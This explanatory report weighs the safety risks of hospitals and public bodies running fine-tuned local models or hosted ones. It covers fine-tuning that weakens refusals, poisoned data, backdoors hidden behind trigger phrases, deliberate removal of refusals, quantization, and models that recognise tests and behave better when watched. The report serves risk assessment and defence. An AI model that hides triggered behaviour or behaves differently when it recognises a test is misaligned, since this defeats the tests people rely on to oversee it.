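Fine-tuning a local model, for example on a hospital's own discharge letters, can make it refuse fewer harmful requests, even if the training data contain nothing harmful. Early experiments found large drops in refusals of harmful requests, but some newer ones that trained models more as a real user would found little change. Part of the disagreement is about how to measure refusals.

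### How fine-tuning changes a model

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 sets of case notes, each with the letter that a doctor wrote from them. The training software feeds the model a set of notes, calculates how likely the model was to produce the doctor's letter, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that letter more likely. It usually goes through the whole collection several times, and each pass is an epoch. If $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $u_i$ for the notes and $a_i$ for the doctor's letter, the software looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ that makes

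$$-\sum_{i=1}^{1000} \log p(a_i \mid u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

as small as possible. Nothing in this formula concerns harmful requests. If a change that improves the letters also weakens the refusals, the training goes ahead with it.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and it needs much more memory than running the model does. Many institutions would therefore use the cheaper method introduced in *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation. It freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains only a small correction, the product of two narrow matrices:

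$$W' = W + AB^{T}$$

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. If $A$ and $B$ have eight columns each, they hold 65,536 numbers in total, or 0.4% as many. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA reduced the number of trained parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three. The hospital can also keep the correction in a separate file and get the original model back by leaving it out.

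### The 2023 experiments

The best-known result comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests with harmful answers, for less than $0.20. They tested the model on 330 other harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Fine-tuning raised the share of answers with the worst rating from 1.8% to 88.8%.

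They also tried Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. These did less damage, but still some (shares of answers with the worst rating, in per cent):

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama 2 7B, before | Llama 2 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten harmful examples | 1.8 | 88.8 | 0.3 | 50.0 |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5 | 31.8 | 0.3 | 16.1 |
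| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5 | 23.9 | 0.6 | 12.1 |

Both models are long out of date. The losses also depended on the training settings, and were generally larger when each training step changed Llama's weights more.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is a closed model that OpenAI fine-tunes on customers' data on its own computers, so closed models offered for fine-tuning had the same problem as open-weight ones. OpenAI's checks did not flag even the plainly harmful examples. The company seems to have improved its safeguards since. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned the closed GPT-4o mini on the same two harmless datasets, for $17 and $38 per run. It became slightly safer, while the open-weight models in the study became less safe. The record of the training run mentioned a safety evaluation, so the researchers suspect that OpenAI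 had added safeguards. A hospital that fine-tunes a local model has to do this evaluation itself.

OpenAI's monitoring also interfered with the research. The company warned the researchers that their account was generating political campaign material, almost certainly because of questions in the safety test. A hospital that tests a hosted model this way might want to tell the provider first.

### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

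The simplest explanation is that a model forgets some of what it learned before, including when to refuse, as it learns new material. Fraser and colleagues tested this by training a small Llama model on the questions from Alpaca and Dolly, with the model's own answers in place of the original ones. The training process was the same, but the content was no longer new to the model, and it lost much less of its safety training. This is a concern for a hospital that wants to teach a model its house style, because the point of that training is to make the model write differently.

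*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several other explanations. One is that refusal training is shallow and mainly affects the first few words of an answer. Fine-tuning on thousands of helpful answers makes a helpful opening more likely, and the rest of the answer tends to follow from the opening. Another is that safety depends on a small share of the weights, so a small change to those weights can do a lot of damage. A third, called "elasticity", is that a model learns from far more text in its original training than in its safety training, so further training lets it spring back towards its earlier behaviour. Other researchers think the problem comes from the fine-tuning data, either from how it relates to the developer's safety data or from particular features of its content.

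Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested whether a few unfortunate examples cause the damage. After they trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100 random examples from Alpaca, it fulfilled 76% of harmful requests. When they instead picked the 100 examples whose effect on the weights least resembled that of harmful data, it still fulfilled 53%. Careful data selection reduces the damage, but not enough for a hospital to rely on it.

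Their explanation is that the fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests, but its last layers, the final stages through which it processes text, no longer turn that detection into a refusal. Copying the final layer's internal state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 97% of the safe model's tendency to start with a refusal. Making the fine-tuned models begin with an apology cut the share of harmful requests fulfilled from 86% to 35% in one version of Llama and from 60% to 2% in another that had had more safety training.

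After training on 100 harmless examples, refusals became eleven times as sensitive to small changes in the final layer's weights, while answers to science questions became only 1.2 times as sensitive. This increase could be more a symptom than a cause of the drop in refusals, since a model that has become unlikely to refuse tends to show this sensitivity anyway. The copying experiment is better evidence because it changed the model's behaviour directly.

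The size of the loss depended greatly on the method of training. The table shows results for Alpaca, with a general-knowledge test called MMLU alongside (all in per cent):

| Model and method | Harmful requests fulfilled: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU score: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, full | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
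| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, full | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 74.3 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 74.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |

Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples left Llama scoring barely above 25% on MMLU, which is about what guessing would score on its four-choice questions. No hospital would deploy such a model. The LoRA version trained on 5,000 examples is more worrying because it kept almost all of its general knowledge but fulfilled about seven times as many harmful requests as before.

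### Realistic training and unstable measurements

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council think that many such experiments use arbitrary settings. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (June 2026), they argue that researchers should first train a model as a real user would, to do well at a particular task, and only then measure its safety. They used LoRA to fine-tune four small models, Llama with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. The training data were general instructions, school maths, two sets of science questions and a set of yes/no questions. They ran five epochs with four settings, and after each epoch they sent the model 1,840 harmful prompts from four existing safety tests.

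Harmfulness generally rose in the first or second epoch and then fell. Task accuracy usually peaked at the end, so a team that kept the most accurate version would usually have avoided the most harmful ones. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as harmful as they started. Qwen3 4B, which gave harmful answers to 27% of the prompts before fine-tuning, became less harmful. Only the smallest Llama became more harmful on average. The researchers don't know why refusals recover.

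Some of the apparent harm came from misclassified replies. One set of science questions required a single letter as the answer, and models trained on it sometimes replied to harmful requests with a letter too. Llama Guard, Meta's model for detecting unsafe content, classed many of these replies as unsafe. After this training, the most accurate version of Qwen3 4B had a harmfulness rate of 49%, much of which came from meaningless answers. Replying "C" to a question about explosives is harmless, but a meaningless "yes" might cause harm if the model controls a device or approves applications.

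The choice of test could also reverse the conclusion. After maths training, Llama 8B was safer than the original model on one of the four sets of prompts and less safe on another.

The effect of fine-tuning on safety also varies by chance. When Fraser and colleagues repeated the same training with different random starting values, one model fulfilled 73% of harmful requests after one run and 82% after another, a difference of about 40 requests in their test of 440. Even a single trained model can respond inconsistently. When a user asked for insults aimed at Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama rebuked the user on one occasion and wrote a xenophobic attack on another.

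But random variation alone doesn't explain the losses. Every open-weight model that Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned became substantially more harmful, and training for more epochs did not restore the refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama 3.1 8B after LoRA training on school maths. The Canadian study used the same model, method and maths dataset, but the model's harmfulness rate rose only from 5.1% to 6.9%.

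These differences matter in practice. Suppose a health service's public chatbot receives 100 harmful requests a year. Based on the Canadian result for maths, fine-tuning would increase the number it fulfils from about five to about seven. Based on Guo and colleagues' result for Llama with LoRA and 5,000 examples, the number would rise from six to 45. A small loss of safety seems more likely for a hospital that uses LoRA and trains for a specific task, but the evidence isn't strong enough to justify skipping tests of the finished model.

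### Models fine-tuned for medicine

In their robot study, Nakao and Takemoto found no clear evidence that fine-tuning models for medicine made them safer. They compared 14 medical models with the general models they came from, and only seven of the medical models were safer. The medical models' average violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45).

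Results differed between developers, which the averages don't show. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than the Llama models they came from, while OpenBioLLM, Meditron3 and Aloe were less safe than theirs. UltraMedical and OpenBioLLM both started from Llama 3 and specialise in medicine, so the way each team trained its model probably mattered more than the subject. Google's MedGemma was safer than its general counterpart at 27 billion parameters but less safe at 4 billion. Many of these models were also built on models that were not very safe to begin with, since every Llama model in the study broke the ethical principles in more than 60% of its responses.

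Simple fixes can fail on such models too. Adding a reminder to behave responsibly raised the smaller MedGemma's refusal rate on harmless instructions from 7% to 96%. A robot using it would have been safe, but it would have refused too many ordinary instructions to be useful.

### Restoring and protecting refusals

If fine-tuning leaves a model's ability to recognize harmful requests intact, restoring its refusals should take little extra training. Guo and colleagues found that after training on 100 harmless examples, ten harmful requests paired with refusals were enough to bring the rate of harmful responses back to zero. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 were enough. General ability mostly held up, but one version of Llama lost 11 points on a reading test. Tests of general ability don't show whether the repaired model now refuses legitimate questions about overdoses or violence, so a hospital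 would have to check this separately.

Mixing refusals into the training data from the start worked less well in the 2023 experiments. When Qi and colleagues added 500 safety examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses after fine-tuning was 20% instead of 32%, still well above its rate before fine-tuning. Adding 1,000 examples did no better.

Safe LoRA, a method that needs neither extra data nor extra training, comes from Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*. It uses the fact that developers often publish two versions of a model, one before it learned to follow instructions and refuse, and one after. For each layer, the method works as follows:

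1. Subtract the weights of the earlier version from those of the finished one. The difference, $V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}$, shows how the developer's training moved the weights.
2. Project the hospital's LoRA change, $\Delta W = AB^T$, onto the directions in $V$. The fast version of the method calculates $C\,\Delta W$, where $C = VV^T/\lVert V\rVert_F$ and $\lVert V\rVert_F$ measures the overall size of $V$. This mostly keeps the parts of the change that lie along directions in which the developer moved the weights a lot.
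3. Compare the original change with the projected one. If their similarity falls below a chosen threshold, use the projected change for that layer, and otherwise keep the original.

The threshold limits the damage to the new skill. In a test that trained Llama 2 to summarise conversations, projecting about 11% of the layers gave a good balance between safety and skill, while Llama 3 needed about 35%. One weakness is that $V$ contains everything that turned the raw model into an assistant, not only the refusals. The method also needs the raw model, so a hospital can't use it in this form if the developer published only the finished one.

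Safe LoRA worked well for Llama 2 on ordinary summaries. LoRA training had raised the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse from 3.0% to 9.7%, and Safe LoRA lowered it to 3.9% without reducing the quality of the summaries. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the loss in task performance varied more. The table shows the percentages for task accuracy, then harmful answers, for the two larger models. Each column after the first shows one version chosen from up to 20 trained versions, the most accurate for LoRA and either the most accurate or the safest for Safe LoRA.

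| Model and task | Before training | LoRA | Safe LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, maths | 45.9 / 5.1 | 68.5 / 6.9 | 67.8 / 3.2 | 49.7 / 2.5 |
| Llama 8B, science | 48.1 / 5.1 | 74.1 / 3.6 | 69.9 / 6.7 | 67.7 / 3.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, maths | 44.4 / 6.8 | 76.8 / 7.0 | 81.6 / 5.9 | 71.0 / 5.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, science | 23.7 / 6.8 | 77.7 / 5.7 | 75.9 / 9.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 |

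For Llama and maths, Safe LoRA could halve the harmful answers while lowering accuracy by less than one point, but the safest version lost nearly everything the model had learned. For Qwen and science, both versions of Safe LoRA were less accurate and more harmful than plain LoRA. A hospital can't tell in advance which result it will get, so it would have to train several versions and test each one for both accuracy and safety.

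### What a hospital's team would notice

A team that fine-tunes a model on discharge letters will read some of the new letters and see whether they have improved. The team will probably also notice if the model starts answering unrelated questions in the form of a letter or becomes much worse at general work.

A hospital could easily miss a loss of refusals, because doctors rarely ask for anything the model should refuse. Staff who were tired of needless refusals might even see the change as progress, and they would have no reason to check whether the model had also begun to comply with more harmful requests. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) trains models to answer harmless requests that they used to refuse, and examines when they also start answering harmful ones. A court that trained Llama to stop refusing paragraphs from criminal judgments would run the same risk.

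Poisoned training data, meaning examples that someone has planted to change the model's behaviour, can be just as hard to notice from the model's work. Hsu and colleagues added 100 harmful examples to 1,000 ordinary summaries. The results after LoRA training, in per cent, were:

| Model | Training data | Summary quality | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Clean | 49.6 | 9.7 |
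| Llama 2 7B | Poisoned | 50.7 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Clean | 49.0 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Poisoned | 49.4 | 20.6 |

A team that looked only at the summaries would have found nothing wrong. The last column is a rough measure because it counts every answer without a typical refusal phrase, but the increase is too large to ignore. Safe LoRA reduced the figure to about 9% for Llama 2 and 10% for Llama 3.

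The team could have found this poison easily by reading the data. If 100 of 1,100 examples are openly harmful, the chance that a random sample of 50 contains none of them is about

$$\left(\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}100}\right)^{50} \approx 0.009$$

or less than 1%. Automatic filters may do worse than a person. When Qi and colleagues ran three moderation tools on 100 harmful answers, the tools flagged between 17 and 27 of them, while GPT-4 flagged all 100 examples.

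Some poisoned training examples look harmless. In another experiment, ten such examples taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to obey every instruction, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 87%. Neither the moderation tools nor GPT-4 flagged any of the ten. However, these examples were the whole training set, and they might have had little effect if mixed with 1,000 real letters.

Testing the finished model can also miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a request contains a secret phrase. Qi and colleagues built one into GPT-3.5 Turbo. In a safety test without the phrase, the model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of requests, close to the original model's 1.8%, so a hospital that didn't know the phrase would almost certainly approve it. With the phrase added, the rate was 63.3%.

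An attacker needs access to the training set to plant such data. A stranger who writes to a ministry usually controls only the letter, and officials write the reply that the model learns to imitate. The risk is greater if the ministry buys training data or downloads them from a public website.

These studies measure refusals. A model's resistance to instructions hidden in documents also comes partly from training, so fine-tuning could weaken it too, but a refusal score doesn't show by how much. A hospital that fine-tunes an agent would also have to retest it for hijacking.

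### Deliberate removal

Someone who wants to remove a model's refusals can do so cheaply. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured what this changes. They work at FAR.AI, a research organisation that studies AI safety. To estimate how dangerous a model is in practice, they multiply its accuracy on a test of knowledge related to weapons by the share of dangerous requests it fulfils:

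$$\text{effective danger} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

A model's accuracy can be multiplied by the share of dangerous requests it fulfills, and the safety gap is the difference in this product before and after someone removes the model's safeguards. Most of the original Llama 3 models fulfilled fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology, while altered versions fulfilled up to 95%. The alteration hardly changed the models' knowledge. Accuracy was about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model and 85% for the 405-billion-parameter model. If both fulfilled 95% of requests after the alteration, the product would rise from less than 0.05 to 0.52 for the small model and from less than 0.05 to 0.81 for the large one. The gap therefore grows with the size of the model.

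This is only a rough estimate of danger, because the knowledge test uses harmless multiple-choice questions, and a model that can answer them may still fail at a real weapons problem. The study also covers only two model families, both from 2024.

Some researchers have tried to build open-weight models whose safeguards survive tampering. In May 2026, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav) tested two such methods against attacks that need few resources and no training. The attacks raised the share of harmful requests fulfilled from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, the protection and the test. One method resisted the attacks clearly better than the other, and the paper's new defence lowered the success rates by 10–20%. But the protected models were generally worse at following ordinary instructions. *Beyond Harmful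 Fine-Tuning* likewise found that protection against harmful training did not stop kinds of tampering that take fewer resources.

### The organisation's own risk

These results matter a great deal for the debate about whether developers should publish weights, but less for a hospital deciding whether to download them, because outsiders can alter their own copies whatever the hospital does. For the same reason, the hospital would gain little from a tamper-resistant model, which might also write worse letters.

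The hospital's own risk increases if someone alters the copy it uses, since that copy may have access to patient records, control equipment or answer the public in the hospital's name. An administrator with control of the server can do this, but an ordinary user can't. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who host a model themselves may not need to change its weights, because they can manipulate its instructions or internal calculations while it runs. Comparing the weights with the developer's original file would therefore not reveal every kind of tampering.

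For most purposes, a malicious administrator would gain little from removing a model's refusals, because someone who controls the server can often copy the records directly. The exception is a system that other people depend on. If an administrator removed the refusals from a robot's model, nurses would go on trusting the robot, and a patient or visitor could then get it to do things it used to refuse. An administrator of a hosted frontier model could change its instructions but not its weights or the provider's filters, so local deployment gives insiders somewhat more power to remove safeguards.

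A hospital can also download a model that has already lost its refusals. Some public versions advertise this, and an IT department could pick one by mistake or because staff had complained about refusals. Other models lose their refusals unintentionally, and Dombrowski and colleagues note that well-meaning people who fine-tune a model may then publish it or offer it as a service. A hospital that downloads a medical model inherits the effects of someone else's training, including any poisoned data. The same is true of a compressed copy that a stranger made to fit a smaller graphics card. Downloading the developer's own files and compressing them in-house avoids most of this risk, though it takes more skill. If the hospital wants a medical model from a third party, it can run the same harmful requests through that model and the original to see how much the fine-tuning changed the responses.

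## Testing before release and repair afterwards

Serious attacks are too rare for a hospital to learn from experience how well its model resists them, so it has to rely on tests, most of which someone else ran on a slightly different system. Tests also miss some flaws. When someone finds one later, the provider of a hosted model can fix it for all its customers at once, while each local operator has to fix its own copy.

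### What developers disclose

Anthropic says that its own teams, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before its release. No tester found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills. But within three days of the release, the government had learned of the narrower technique that led to the suspension. Much of the testing concerned misuse for hacking, so it shows little about whether a doctor would get a correct summary from the model.

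CAISI notes that Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, published no results for the model on hacking skills, refusals or agent hijacking. TechNode (2026) reports that Z.ai planned to hold back the weights of the next version, GLM-5.3, for two weeks for further safety evaluation. But the model card that accompanies the download, *GLM-5.3*, contains only capability scores. Z.ai probably has safety results, but a ministry can't use them unless it can see them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, recommends publishing evaluation data with the weights.

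Other developers of open-weight models disclose much more. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares the models with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of the time. The gpt-oss models resisted known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini but were worse at following the operator's instructions when a user tried to override them. A hospital that writes "never reveal another patient's details" into its standing instructions can therefore expect less protection from gpt-oss than from o4-mini. The card also reports that, without web access, gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers to 49% of factual questions about people, compared with 36% for o4-mini.

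OpenAI also trained versions of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*. Outside experts made 22 recommendations about this work, and OpenAI acted on 11. One of the reviewers, METR (2025), stresses that it did not assess gpt-oss's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it. This part of the testing had the most outside review, but it covers what strangers might do with the weights, so it is of little use to a hospital.

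Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, is vaguer. It describes the same safety evaluations that Google's closed Gemini models undergo and reports "minimal policy violations", without figures. A hospital can't tell whether that means one answer in a hundred or one in ten thousand. The policies cover content such as hate speech and dangerous advice, and the card gives no results for agent hijacking.

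Before releasing its open-weight model Beam, the American company Reflection AI had outside firms test it. They included two security companies, Gray Swan, which tested it on hijacking, and Irregular, which tested it on hacking. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam refused 88.9% of harmful requests, counting answers that steered the conversation elsewhere as refusals. It also turned away 18.5% of harmless requests. With 501 billion parameters, Beam is too large for most hospitals to run locally.

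### One result, one configuration

A test result applies to a particular combination of weights, compression, standing instructions, filters and tools. CAISI warns that testing GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's service or another host might give different results from its own, especially for safety. It tested the American models' safety with their filters on and their capabilities with the filters off. Combining Opus 4.8's scores from both sets of tests would therefore describe a system that ordinary customers can't buy.

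A hospital that downloads GLM-5.2 could move away from CAISI's configuration in several ways:

| Part of the system | What CAISI tested | What a hospital might run |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer's release | A copy fine-tuned on discharge letters |
| Compression | Eight bits | Four bits, to save memory |
| Standing instructions | The developer's recommendations | The hospital's own, in French or Dutch |
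| Filters | None | A filter the hospital chose |
| Tools | Simulated email, calendar and documents | Patient records and referral letters |

Some of these changes could make the system safer, but CAISI's results can't show which. Compression, like fine-tuning, can weaken refusals.

### Compressed copies

An IT department that compresses a model will usually check that its answers are still good. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined whether this check is enough, using 51 combinations of six small models and various storage formats. In ten of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while the quality of ordinary answers stayed roughly stable or improved. Some examples (changes in percentage points):

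| Model | Format | Change in answer quality | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ, four bits | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ, four bits | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ, four bits | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K, about two bits | +2.4 | −12.3 |

The number of bits alone is a poor guide to whether a version has this hidden loss of refusals. It appeared in seven of the 11 versions in the GPTQ and AWQ formats but in none of the six in Q4_K_M, another four-bit format. One of those six still failed Kadadekar's wider checks. At five bits or more, refusals changed by less than three points.

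Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, found a different pattern in Qwen3 4B. One kind of four-bit compression raised the share of deceptive requests the model went along with from 43% to 54%, and the share of harmful requests it fulfilled from 15% to 19%, though it followed ordinary instructions about as well as before. AWQ lowered the share of harmful requests fulfilled to 11%, the opposite of what Kadadekar found for other models. Each test had only 300 requests, so the smaller changes could be due to chance.

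The researchers also searched for a string of text that would jailbreak the compressed model but not the original. Adding the string raised the share of new harmful requests that the compressed model fulfilled from 44% to 46% and lowered the original's share from 36% to 33%. The effect was small and came mostly from the original becoming more cautious, but someone who tested the string only on the original would have concluded that it was harmless.

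*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that earlier studies also disagree about whether ordinary compression weakens safety, though one found that larger models behave more consistently. A hospital with a 100-billion-parameter model may therefore see smaller changes. Bias is worth checking as well as refusals. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026), compression to three bits produced stereotyped answers to 6–21% of the questions that had been answered without bias at full precision. A benefits office would want to know this before using such a model to assess claimants.

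A hospital can avoid the problem with gpt-oss because it can run the weights as OpenAI released them. OpenAI did the last stage of training with most of the weights already stored at about four bits, so the larger model fits on one 80-gigabyte graphics card.

### A customer's own application

A hospital that buys a frontier service also uses it outside the configuration that was tested. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passes some requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic tested a combination of models and filters. Thousands of hours of searching for jailbreaks might not reveal that this fallback can fail, as it did in the biomedical study by Okonkwo and colleagues, because a test for harmful answers counts an empty reply as a success.

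The gap is wider for agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that answers politely while sending data out through one of its tools. A test of the agent's actions would catch this, but a test of its text would not. A provider can test its model with simulated tools, but only the hospital can test whether its own records system lets the agent open the wrong file.

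Customers of frontier models still have an advantage because the provider has already tested the weights and filters together. A local operator may have to test the weights, the compression and the filters before testing its own application.

### Repairing a newly found flaw

Suppose a researcher discovers a phrase that makes a model obey instructions hidden in emails. If the model is hosted, the researcher can tell the provider, which can add a filter for all users. The provider can also search any conversations it has stored for earlier attacks and close the accounts behind them. Closing accounts stops attackers who use the service directly, but it doesn't stop a stranger without an account from emailing the phrase to a benefits office that uses the model.

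Anthropic had its new filter for the Amazon technique ready within 18 days of the suspension order. It says CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change. It has since opened a programme for reporting jailbreaks and is setting up a team to watch for serious reports around the clock. It proposes to rank jailbreaks by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. This ranking is designed around hacking ability, and a trick that leaks one patient's file adds little to that, so a provider that used only this ranking might not treat the leak as urgent.

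With a local model, the hospital has more to do:

1. It has to hear about the flaw. The developer usually has no list of who downloaded the weights, so the hospital has to follow security news itself.
2. It has to obtain a corrected version, if the developer makes one.
3. It has to repeat its own compression and fine-tuning on the new weights.
4. It has to test the result with its own instructions and tools.
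5. It has to install the new version, and keep the old one in case something goes wrong.

Tse and colleagues point out that fixes to open-weight models work only if users adopt them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

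A new version also usually changes more than the flaw it is meant to fix. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 but had different later training, and by Z.ai's figures its score on ExploitBench, the test of building attacks, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. A ministry that installed it to repair a weakness would also get an agent much better at breaking into computers. According to Tse and colleagues, local operators also had to wait for the weights while Z.ai gave access first to selected security partners and then to users of its hosted service.

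The delay matters because attacks continue in the meantime. Suppose the benefits office receives two hijacking attempts a month and the new phrase works 80% of the time. If a provider takes 18 days to repair the model, the expected number of successful attacks is

$$2 \times \frac{18}{30} \times 0.8 \approx 1$$

If the local operator takes 14 days to hear of the flaw and another 46 to get, test and install a new version, the number is

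$$2 \times \frac{60}{30} \times 0.8 = 3.2$$

All the figures except the 18 days are invented. The office doesn't have to leave the assistant running while it waits. If it cuts off the assistant's email access on day 14, it can expect about 0.75 successful attacks, fewer than if it had waited for the provider. Hearing about a flaw quickly can therefore matter more than installing the repair quickly. A customer of a hosted model can also disconnect its assistant if the provider discloses the flaw before repairing it.

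### Open inspection and frozen versions

Open weights let outsiders look for flaws without the developer's permission. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, and its assessment, dated 22 days after the release, filled much of the gap that Z.ai had left. The UK AI Security Institute notes that testers with full access to a model can also study what happens when someone modifies it, which they can't do if they can only send prompts. A hospital can attack its own copy thousands of times without breaking a provider's rules or setting off its monitoring. The researchers whose safety test drew a warning from OpenAI had set off such monitoring.

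Developers of closed models give some outsiders special access, as when CAISI tested American models with their filters off, but an ordinary hospital is unlikely to get it. Most outside testers of open-weight models study the well-known original releases. The download page for GLM-5.3 lists 37 compressed versions, and probably no one has red-teamed more than a few of them.

A local operator can also keep a version it has tested. A provider can change a hosted model's behavior at any time, as Anthropic did when its new filter for Fable began to block more harmless coding requests. Providers can also make changes that customers don't see. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had covertly limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research and withdrew the policy after criticism, although that limit would hardly have affected a hospital. Providers often let business customers choose a fixed version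 of a model, but they can still change the filters around it, and they eventually retire old versions. The customer then has to retest its application on the provider's timetable.

The faulty GPT-4o update shows both a disadvantage and an advantage of central control, because OpenAI could send the update to its users and then quickly withdraw it. A hospital using a frozen local model would not have received the faulty update or the fix.

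A frozen model also keeps any flaws that the hospital's tests missed. The training data for gpt-oss end in June 2024, so the model lacks information about a drug approved in 2025 unless the hospital supplies it, and attackers keep finding new techniques. A hospital that validated its copy two years ago therefore has to repeat some of the tests even though the weights are identical. A stable version probably matters more than fast repairs for an assistant that only tidies up letters, but fast repairs probably matter more for an agent that reads mail from the public.

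### Models that recognise tests

All these tests are reliable only if a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. Tse and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves in real use.

Suppose an agent misuses its access in 1% of test runs. In the worst case, it recognises 80% of the tests and behaves perfectly in all of those. Its rate of misuse in the remaining runs, and perhaps in real work, would then be

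$$\frac{0.01}{1 - 0.8} = 0.05$$

or five times the published figure. A model may also recognise a test and behave no differently, in which case the 1% would be right. A published score alone doesn't show which is true.

When a model can recognise that it is being tested, tests of misconduct become less reliable, and tests of accuracy are affected less. A model that misreads radiology reports will probably do so whether or not it recognises the test. Small local models are probably worse at recognising tests than frontier models, so their results may be more reliable, even if they are less impressive. That difference should shrink as local models improve.

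Operators of some open-weight models can look for signs that the model recognises when it is being tested. OpenAI chose not to train gpt-oss to avoid particular thoughts in its written reasoning, so that operators could monitor that reasoning. A hospital could search it for remarks about being in a test. Finding none would be only weak evidence that the model had not recognised the test, because a model may do so without mentioning it.

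Making the test more like real work also helps. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends a trial in "shadow mode", in which the agent works on real inputs but the software blocks it from changing or sending anything. Real referral letters give the agent fewer clues that it is being tested than invented ones do, although it might notice that its actions have no effect. A hospital can run such a trial with a local or a hosted model, but with a hosted model it would have to send real patient letters to the provider before it knew whether the system was safe to use.

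## What public bodies have chosen

Governments and public services mostly cite data control, language and cost as reasons for their choice of model. They publish much less about how their models handle harmful requests or hidden instructions, or how they retest those models after an update. Some probably run such tests in private, since publishing the weak points of a working system would help attackers. Ukraine is the most informative example because it uses both a closed frontier model and a local open-weight one, and is also building a national model.

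### Ukraine's preference for its own servers

*Ukraine to pick AI models operated without provider control, official says* (Marchandon and Lo Nostro, 2026) reports that Ukraine will favour AI systems it can run itself and limit those that stay under the provider's control, such as the main models of OpenAI and Anthropic. Roman Kyslyi, chief AI officer at the Ministry of Digital Transformation, said in July that the Fable 5 suspension had confirmed the need for this.

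But the preference came before the suspension. In an interview published two days before the US order, Kyslyi insisted that Ukrainians' data must stay in Ukraine (Шевченко, 2026, *Від цього залежить наше майбутнє*). He conceded that open models can hardly compete with the largest ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, but thought they were good enough for most tasks.

Officials have been less consistent about Chinese models. In 2025 Oleksandr Bornyakov, then deputy minister, ruled out DeepSeek and Qwen for the national model, according to Reuters' *Ukraine developing independent AI system with Google open technology, ministry says* (2025). Kyslyi said in July 2026 that a model's origin was not the deciding factor, as long as Ukraine could run it on its own infrastructure.

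### The Diia assistant on Gemini

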